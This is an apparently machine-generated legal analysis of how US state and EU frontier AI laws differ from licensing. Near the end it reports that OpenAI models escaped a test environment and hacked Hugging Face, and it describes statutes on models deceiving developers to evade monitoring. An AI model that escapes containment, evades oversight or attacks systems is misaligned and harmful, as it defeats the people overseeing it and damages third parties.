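# Frontier AI disclosure laws and a treaty duty to license: what separates them and what approval powers would take

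## What makes a rule a license

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the kind that run products such as ChatGPT. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the companies building these models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or notify an authority. Several proposed treaties go further and would require governments to license the development of these models, or to forbid it unless an official has approved it.

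Licensing was once the more popular idea. OpenAI openly argued for it in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine frontier AI bills, codes and company proposals that runs to June 2026. The comparison found four duties in all nine: to write a safety framework, to publish it, to assess a model's risks and to reduce them. A developer can perform all four without any official making a decision. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly described that state's law as taking "a very light-touch approach", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety.

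If a treaty required its parties to license frontier AI development, a government that had a disclosure law and did not want to legislate again would be tempted to say it already complied. Whether it could say so honestly depends on what counts as a license, and lawyers use that word for several quite different things.

### What the law controls, and when

*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, has the clearest definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The total number of operations that computer chips perform during training is called training compute. It includes later rounds such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer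 can cross the threshold well after its original training run has ended.

Legislators regulate by compute because a company has to plan and pay for its computing in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria and tolerably on the third. But it is only a rough proxy for what worries legislators, which is what a model can do, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The EU sets its threshold lower and, as CSIS notes, can also designate smaller models directly.

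Knowing in advance whether a rule applies matters more for a license than for a disclosure duty. A company can publish a missed report late, but if it unknowingly began without the permission it needed, it has already broken the law.

There are three separate moments at which the law can step in.

- Training, when the developer runs the computation that produces the model.
- Internal use, when the developer puts the model to work inside the company, for instance on its own software or research, before any customer has seen it.
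- Public release. California's word is "deploy", which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending it to an outside evaluator does not count.

SB 53 treats training, internal use and release differently. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run meant to pass the threshold. Larger companies that use a model internally must periodically send summaries of their risk assessments to a state office. A developer that releases a model must publish a report by the time it releases the model.

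A refusal would also have a different effect at each moment. Before training, it would prevent the model from being made. Before internal use, it would keep the company from putting the model to work, but the model would already exist and someone could steal it. Before release, it would keep the model from the public, though the company may have relied on it for months. After release, the effect would depend on how the developer released the model. If customers reach it through the company's servers, the company can switch it off. If the company has distributed the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no order will bring the copies back.

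Whether a country licenses frontier AI is therefore three questions, and the answers could differ. A treaty duty to license *development* would most naturally cover training, and a state that approved only releases would leave training unlicensed.

### From disclosure to permission

The table lists five kinds of control that recur in this area, from weakest to strongest, with a familiar example of each.

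| Control | What the firm must do | What an official can do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report information | Penalize a missing or false statement | The ingredients list on packaged food |
| Notification | Tell an authority that it has met a stated condition, then carry on | Ask questions and investigate while the activity continues | A doctor reporting a case of measles |
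| Registration | Have a complete filing on record before acting | Send back an incomplete filing; accept a complete one | Forming a company by filing its papers |
| Suspension power | Nothing in advance | Stop or restrict the activity after finding a danger or a breach | A recall of a toy that children choke on |
| License | Obtain individual permission before acting | Refuse, attach conditions, revoke | A driving license |

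Disclosure, registration and suspension powers do not quite fit on a single scale. Registration requires the paperwork earlier than disclosure does, but it gives the official nothing to decide. A suspension power gives the official a weighty decision, but only once the activity is under way. Statutes often combine registration with a suspension power, so that a firm notifies the authority and starts, and the authority may stop it later. The EU AI Act works roughly this way.

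Both a license and a strong suspension power let an official stop an activity, but they differ in what happens before the official decides. A licensed activity must wait until the applicant has satisfied the authority, whereas an activity subject to suspension continues until the authority has gathered evidence and acted on it. If the office has too few staff, or nobody who understands the technology, everything therefore stops under licensing but proceeds under a suspension power. Much of the dispute over licensing AI is about which of these defaults to choose. People who fear catastrophe from a single model tend to want activity to wait for approval, while those who fear a stalled industry tend to want it to continue unless the authority intervenes.

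### A four-part test

For the comparisons that follow, a rule is a license if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is unlawful without permission.
2. An official decides the individual case beforehand.
3. The official may refuse, or attach conditions, on substantive grounds.
4. An official can revoke the permission later.

A driving license meets all of these criteria. Driving without one is an offense. An examiner tests each candidate and can fail a bad driver. The licensing authority can require a driver to wear glasses, and it or a court can take the license away.

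The requirement that acting without approval be unlawful excludes voluntary review. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with several developers to evaluate their models before release (CSIS report), but a company that hasn't signed one is still free to release its model. The requirement that each case be decided individually excludes general rules. A speed limit, for example, restricts drivers, but they don't need an official's permission to drive within it.

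Registration differs from licensing because it gives the official no substantive grounds for refusal. A registrar can refuse a form that lacks a signature, but must accept it once the applicant signs. A ground is substantive when it concerns the activity itself, such as whether a candidate can drive or a medicine is safe. For an AI model, it might be whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Conditions belong under the same heading because a power to refuse often works in practice as "yes, if you first fix this," and an official who could never refuse would have little leverage to demand the fix.

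Revocation is the least essential of the four. Most people would call permission to demolish a house a license, even though there is nothing left to revoke once the house is down. Revocation is included here because permission to train a model covers something nobody has tested, and further training can change the model after an official has looked at it. A permission that could never be revoked would be a much weaker safeguard.

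Some schemes are close to the line between notification and licensing. Companies planning a large merger in the EU must notify the European Commission and then wait. If the Commission doesn't decide by its deadline, the merger counts as approved and may go ahead. This is formally a notification, but it is a license in substance because the companies must wait and the Commission can refuse during the wait. Completing the deal early is unlawful. The Commission can also clear a merger subject to conditions, and it can revoke a clearance that rested on false information.

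### How loosely the law uses the word

Statutes rarely use "license" as narrowly as this. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general law on how US federal agencies make rules and decide cases, defines a "license" to include an agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or "other form of permission" (5 U.S.C. 551(8)). Section 102(4) of New York's *State Administrative Procedure Act* has nearly the same list, but omits memberships and statutory exemptions and ends with a "similar form of permission required by law". Both lists contain "registration", as does the District of Columbia's business-licensing law.

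There are two reasons to doubt that this settles the matter in favor of the tempted government. On a quick reading, it makes registration a license, so a state that requires AI developers to register would be licensing them.

One is in the wording. Both general definitions end with a catch-all about permission, and a court could well read the earlier items in that light, so that a registration counts only if it works as permission rather than merely putting a name on a list. The neighboring definitions of "licensing" support that reading. The federal one covers the grant, denial, revocation, suspension and conditioning of a license, among other steps, and New York's covers grant, denial, revocation and recall. An agency takes these steps when it has a choice. Still, both general definitions use the word "includes", which leaves room for argument, and they list "registration" explicitly.

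The other reason, which seems stronger, is the purpose of the definitions. Each applies only within its own procedural statute. *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 401*, on Public.Law, requires an agency to follow the rules for formal adjudication if another law requires notice and a chance to be heard before a licensing decision. It also keeps an existing license in force until the agency has finally decided on renewal, if the holder applied in time. Provisions like these protect people who deal with agencies, so a legislature that wants to protect more people has good reason to define "license" broadly. An agency's power to refuse a license has to come from the statute that sets up the particular scheme, because the definition doesn't grant it.

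International trade law clearly defines licensing. The WTO's *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures* defines import licensing as any procedure that requires an application or other documents, beyond the usual customs papers, as a prior condition for importing goods. A footnote extends this to similar procedures, whatever a government calls them. The agreement divides licensing into two kinds.

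Automatic licensing is licensing in which approval is "granted in all cases". Anyone who meets the legal requirements for importing the goods must be equally eligible for a license. The authority must approve a complete application on receipt if it can, and within ten working days at most. Governments can use automatic licenses to gather trade data and statistics on the origin of goods, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* for American exporters.

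Non-automatic licensing covers all other licensing. The authority can refuse an applicant, so the agreement adds protections that would be pointless in an automatic system. An applicant who is refused can ask for the reasons and has a right of appeal or review. Processing should normally take no more than 30 days if the authority handles applications as they arrive, or 60 if it considers them all together. If the license serves a purpose other than a quota, the government must publish enough for traders to know the basis on which it grants licenses.

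An automatic import license makes it unlawful to import without a document, and an official handles each application. It fails the four-part test because the official cannot refuse on substantive grounds. It is therefore a registration under the table above, although the treaty calls it a license. If an AI treaty required states only to "license" frontier development, a state could argue that an automatic license is enough and cite import licensing as a credible precedent.

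European telecoms law has the opposite mismatch, a scheme called an "authorisation" under which nobody authorizes individual firms. The *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018), in EUR-Lex's consolidated text, defines a "general authorisation" as a legal framework that ensures rights to provide networks or services and sets the obligations that go with them. The law itself therefore gives every firm permission. Under Article 12, a member state may require a firm to submit a notification, but may not require it to obtain "an explicit decision or any other administrative act" before it starts. Once the firm has notified, it may begin. The state may ask for only eight items in the notification, including the firm's name, its address, a short description of the service and an estimated starting date. A state may keep a provider out only on the EU treaty grounds of public policy, public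 security and public health, and must give reasons and inform the Commission.

Article 30 of the code, as published on EUR-Lex, lets an authority bar a firm from continuing to provide its service after serious or repeated breaches, if milder measures have failed. If the authority has evidence of a breach that immediately and seriously threatens public safety, it can take urgent interim measures before reaching a final decision. It can confirm these for up to three months, and extend them for up to three more if the proceedings are still running. The general authorisation therefore nearly meets the condition about revocation but fails the one about a prior individual decision. It combines notification with a power to suspend, which makes it a useful model for anyone who wants to be able to stop a dangerous activity without vetting every newcomer. The same code keeps individual rights of use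 for radio spectrum, where one operator's signal can interfere with another's. European legislators evidently thought prior permission was justified for only some activities in the sector.

Whether New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, imposes a license can depend on which of these usages is chosen. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It must renew the filing every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The news service MLex, in *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), called these "registration requirements", and New York's statutory list of licenses includes registration.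 However, the heading in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is "Large frontier developer disclosure".

The contents of the filing are the same under both labels, so neither a lawyer for the state arguing from the first nor a critic arguing from the second would have a strong case. The company gives its identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. An official can learn from this who is building the model, but not whether it is safe to build. A treaty drafter who wants more than this has to write in the power to refuse and the grounds for refusal, because calling the rule a "license" creates neither.

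## What the California, New York and Illinois laws let officials do

Long passages of the three states' frontier AI laws match word for word. Each law uses the 10^26 threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

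Of the three state laws, New York's is the closest to a license because it has a filing rule for large developers, and California's has no similar rule.

### California: a company must obey the rules it writes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

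A large developer must write a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages these risks, publish it on its website and comply with it. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the statute sets no minimum for any of them. A company that seldom hires outside assessors could probably comply by explaining when it does.

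No official approves the framework. The company doesn't have to send it to the state, and may rewrite it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model with some dangerous ability until a particular safeguard works. The company would break California law if it released the model anyway, but probably not if it first deleted that rule and published its reasons.

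A framework has more force than a voluntary promise, but the company decides how much to promise. The penalty for breaking a promise also gives lawyers a reason to draft vague ones. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but this does little to prevent vague promises, because they aren't false.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must provide basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a company can publish it and release the model at the same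 time, leaving officials no chance to read the report and object before the release.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models it uses internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, and the agency must keep them confidential. The agency learns what the developer has concluded about its own models, but SB 53 gives it no power to overrule those conclusions.

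The Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office must review the reports it receives and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It cannot order the developer to do anything about the incident.

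Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large developers, although frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The chapter of SB 53 on frameworks and reports does not provide for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Another part of the bill lets an employee who works on safety and suffers retaliation for raising the alarm ask a court for a temporary injunction. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules. California's legislators evidently knew how to write an injunction into the bill, but they did not provide one for dangers from the model.

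SB 53 does not meet the first condition of the four-part test. A developer that has published its documents may train, use and release a model without anyone's permission, so officials have no approval to refuse or revoke.

### New York: no filing, no model

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, adopts most of California's scheme. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states as identical. That is nearly right, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which gives a prosecutor a slightly more specific duty to enforce than California's "approaches". Companies must also report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days.

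Under Section 1428 of New York's law, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. California has no equivalent. The three verbs roughly match training, release and internal use. Read alone, this sentence of the law looks like a licensing rule.

Under the text from the New York State Senate, the statement has to give only the company's names, addresses, three contacts and ownership. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.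 It also pays a proportionate share of the state's cost of running the law.

A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Ignoring the rule for a year would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies to a company. The Attorney General might add a larger penalty for failing to transmit a required document. Still, the daily penalty looks like a late-filing fee, so legislators probably didn't think of section 1428 as a barrier to dangerous models.

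The section also has gaps. It does not cover a newcomer before its first qualifying training run. The Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a company could train a model in another state without filing if it kept that model out of New York.

### Could the office reject a complete filing?

The filings go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The department already licenses banks and insurers, which raises the question of whether the RAISE Act lets it license AI developers too.

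DIGIT could arguably use the filing requirement to stop a developer from operating if its evidence of safety is weak. The developer's statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let DIGIT ask for more than the listed items. Section 1429 also lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that facilitate safety and transparency. DIGIT might use these powers to require evidence of safety testing in the statement, then treat weak evidence as an incomplete filing. A developer without a complete filing is not allowed to operate.

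This argument fails at its last step. DIGIT could probably require a developer to describe its tests, and it could send back a statement that omitted the description. But a statement that includes the description is complete, even if the tests were poor. The rulemaking section mentions "reporting or publication requirements for information". A rule that a filing takes effect only when officials are satisfied with the model's safety would be a different kind of requirement, and the legislature didn't grant the power to make such a rule.

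The rest of section 1428 also suggests that DIGIT has no licensing power. It contains no standard for judging a statement, no deadline for a decision and no appeal against a refusal, all of which one would expect in a licensing statute. The only hearing it provides for concerns penalties. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers "who have filed", so a company gets onto the list by filing and needs no approval. DIGIT cannot cancel a statement. A statement goes out of date when the two years run out or the facts change, and the developer can then file a new one.

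Under New York's law, a large developer needs DIGIT's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it only has to tell the state its schedule. That agreement is the only thing DIGIT can refuse a developer, so the office has no say over whether a model should run.

New York is also building up its expertise. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. A company could still carry on after a well-informed and highly critical review. The criticism would have legal force only if it showed that the company had left out something the Act requires, made a misleading statement or broken its own framework.

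Section 1428 therefore meets the first condition of the test in form only. Developing a model without a filing is unlawful, but the company produces the filing itself, and no official decides the individual case, refuses on substantive grounds or revokes anything. This makes the requirement an unusually minimal form of registration.

### The deployment ban that New York removed

The first version the legislature passed, in June 2025, went much further. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Developers had to test for this risk before release. As Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out, the law did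 not quantify how much risk was unreasonable.

Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She was referring to the bill in general, though the objection fits phrases like "unreasonable risk". Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the amendment on January 6 (New York State Assembly, 2026). It repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that had no deployment ban. Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

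Under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk itself and decided whether to release the model. No official would have reviewed the case first, so the ban would not have been a licensing requirement either. The state could only have argued afterward that the developer had judged wrongly.

The first version would have let the Attorney General ask a court whether a release was too dangerous. The amended Act drops the ban, so she can ask only whether the company published the right documents, told the truth in them and did what it had promised. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework has a good defense on all three points, however dangerous its model may be.

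There was still a reasonable case against the ban. A company would have had to release a model without knowing whether a judge might later find the risk unreasonable, and nobody measures the risks of this technology well. A license would have been stricter but would have settled the matter in advance, at least between the company and the regulator. New York had written the substantive standard of a licensing law without a procedure for companies to find out whether they had met it, and the amendment dealt with that uncertainty by dropping the standard.

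### Illinois and the auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, regard it as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws because it requires an independent audit every year. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also repeats New York's filing rule almost word for word, with yearly renewal and the same penalty of $1,000 a day.

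| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who approves the framework | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Filing before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
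| Schedule for internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or as the developer specifies | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or as the agency agrees |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The audit starts in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the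 premises and take no copies.

The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

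Illinois's audit requirement is a stronger check than either of the other states has. An outside auditor will see whether a company did the tests it claims to have done, and a published finding that it didn't would give the Attorney General most of the evidence needed for a case. But the auditor measures the company against the company's own framework and doesn't certify that a model is safe. A bad report doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The law penalizes a company for failing to have an audit, but not for failing the audit itself unless the failure also breaches another duty. Illinois therefore has the same result as New York on the four-part test.

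Illinois also doesn't vet auditors beforehand, which is a weakness because companies choose their own and have an incentive to pick lenient ones. Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, address this problem. SB 813 relies on independent verification organizations, which are government-licensed private assessors that examine how developers manage risk. AB 1405 is about enrolling AI auditors with the state.

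An assessor's license of this kind is a license in the full sense if officials can refuse it to an incompetent applicant and take it away from a careless assessor. But officials decide only whether a firm is fit to examine AI developers, which leaves open whether any particular model should exist. A state with such a system could truthfully report that it licenses part of the AI industry, and treaty drafters should anticipate that claim.

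### Stopping a company through the courts

None of the three laws lets an official order a developer to stop. A judge might still issue such an order if an attorney general can find a legal basis for requesting it.

New York's Act does not itself provide for an injunction. Section 1427 lets the Attorney General sue "to recover a civil penalty" and doesn't mention injunctions. A comparison chart from January 2026 listed an injunction among her remedies, which doesn't match the amended text, probably because the legislature had not yet passed the amendment. Lawyers were still summarizing the version that Hochul had signed in December, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) did.

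Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, a general statute that attorneys general have long used against businesses, offers a way around the gap. It lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in the running of a business. Repeated breaches of the RAISE Act should qualify as illegality. Section 1424 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", so a company would have a rather weak argument that the legislature meant penalties to be the Act's only remedy.

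The effect of such an order would depend on the breach. If a company had not filed its disclosure statement, the court could presumably forbid it to operate a frontier model in New York until it filed, which it could do quickly. If the company had violated its own framework, the court could order it to comply. That could block a release that the framework prohibits, at least until the company amended the framework. The court would not decide in either case whether the model was safe enough.

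California is already investigating an incident that shows how narrow SB 53 is. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment, connected to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. He argued in the California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models, even during testing.

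California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports two grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither that article nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

A prosecutor might look to other laws because the Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a hack of one company is unlikely to reach the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test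 designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack might fit this definition, but a company could dispute that on many grounds. One of the two models involved was also unreleased, so no transparency report was due for it.

The remedies also differ. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the judge in the lawsuit to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those under other laws. OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and cites the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since the attack.

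If Bonta wins, the order could look much like conditions on a license. A judge might forbid OpenAI to test certain models until it had better containment. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sought a similar order, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight.

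Unlike the licensing a treaty would require, such an order would apply to only one company, and only after an incident. The company could keep working while the state tried to prove its case, unless the court granted an interim order. All other developers could start their next training runs without asking permission. The order is closest to a suspension power, but an official could only request it from a court, and the request would rest on a general duty not to endanger or mislead the public rather than on a rule about AI models.

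Both cases fit a wider pattern. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) observes that state attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection law when suing over AI. Little other evidence is available yet. California's first public summary of incident reports, which will contain anonymized and aggregated figures, is due in January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

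New York has opened its registration portal, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Their quarterly risk summaries will be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A spokesperson declined to give reporters details of how the state would deal with companies that don't register, The Paypers reports. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still recruiting lawyers later that month.

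Both governors have shown interest in going further. Newsom has signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is considering adding an emergency mechanism to the RAISE Act to isolate or shut down a model that is out of control. This would give New York the power to suspend AI models, though not to license them, if an official could order the developer to use the mechanism. If only the developer could decide to use it, it would be one more safety measure for companies to install.

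## What the EU AI Act lets the Commission do, and what an approval rule would change

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, has been able to demand that a developer take a frontier model off the market, and to fine a developer that refuses. An American attorney general who wants a model removed must persuade a judge. But nobody needs the Commission's permission to train a model or release one in Europe, so the Commission must find a reason to intervene before it can use this power.

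### Which models the Act covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, on which companies build such products. That chapter places its heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

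Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have duties under EU law but none under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

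The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission lists the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria.

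Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan their computing in advance, so they can usually tell before a training run begins that the model will meet the condition. Suppose a company decides on March 1 to do a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission by March 15 at the latest, but it may start the run on March 2. Article 52 contains no waiting period, and the Commission doesn't have to reply.

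The company may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer that used a lot of computing power on a mediocre model might make this argument. The Commission must reject it if the company hasn't substantiated it.

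This procedure looks a little like a license application, since a company submits evidence about one model and an official rules on it, but the ruling only decides which duties apply. A company whose evidence is rejected can still train and release its model, but must follow the rules for models with systemic risk. If the Commission itself designated the model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons.

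### Duties that apply without a waiting period

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market. The provider meets this precondition by signing a mandate.

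activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the four extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

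The second duty has no close equivalent in the American state laws. A large developer in California must follow the risk framework it wrote, whereas one in the EU must actually mitigate the risk, and the Commission may disagree about whether it has. The duty also covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. CSIS notes that the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights to the risks that American legislators worry about, which are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

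Because "mitigate" is a vague basis for a compliance program, most of the relevant developers rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it was published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One is a framework for managing systemic risk, due within five business days of its adoption. The other is a Model Report, which covers the risk assessment and safeguards for a particular model and the developer's reasons for going ahead with it.

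The Model Report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version, so the public may have the model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report. Submitting the report early does not start a review period, and the Code has no step at which the AI Office clears a model for release.

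Under Article 55, a developer that hasn't signed the code of practice must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This is better read as a duty to justify those means when asked than as a requirement to get the Commission's approval first, because the article sets no deadline for the assessment and doesn't forbid a release in the meantime.

The Act doesn't mandate third-party evaluations either, as CSIS points out. But signatories of the Code accept a duty to use independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

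### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties themselves began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The table shows what it can do now.

| Article | Power over providers of general-purpose models | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel makes a substantiated request |
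| 92 | Evaluate a model | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
| 93(1)(a) | Request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(1)(b) | Request measures to reduce risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level |
| 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
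| 101 | Fine the provider | An intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to comply with any of the requests above |

The Commission would normally start by requesting information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

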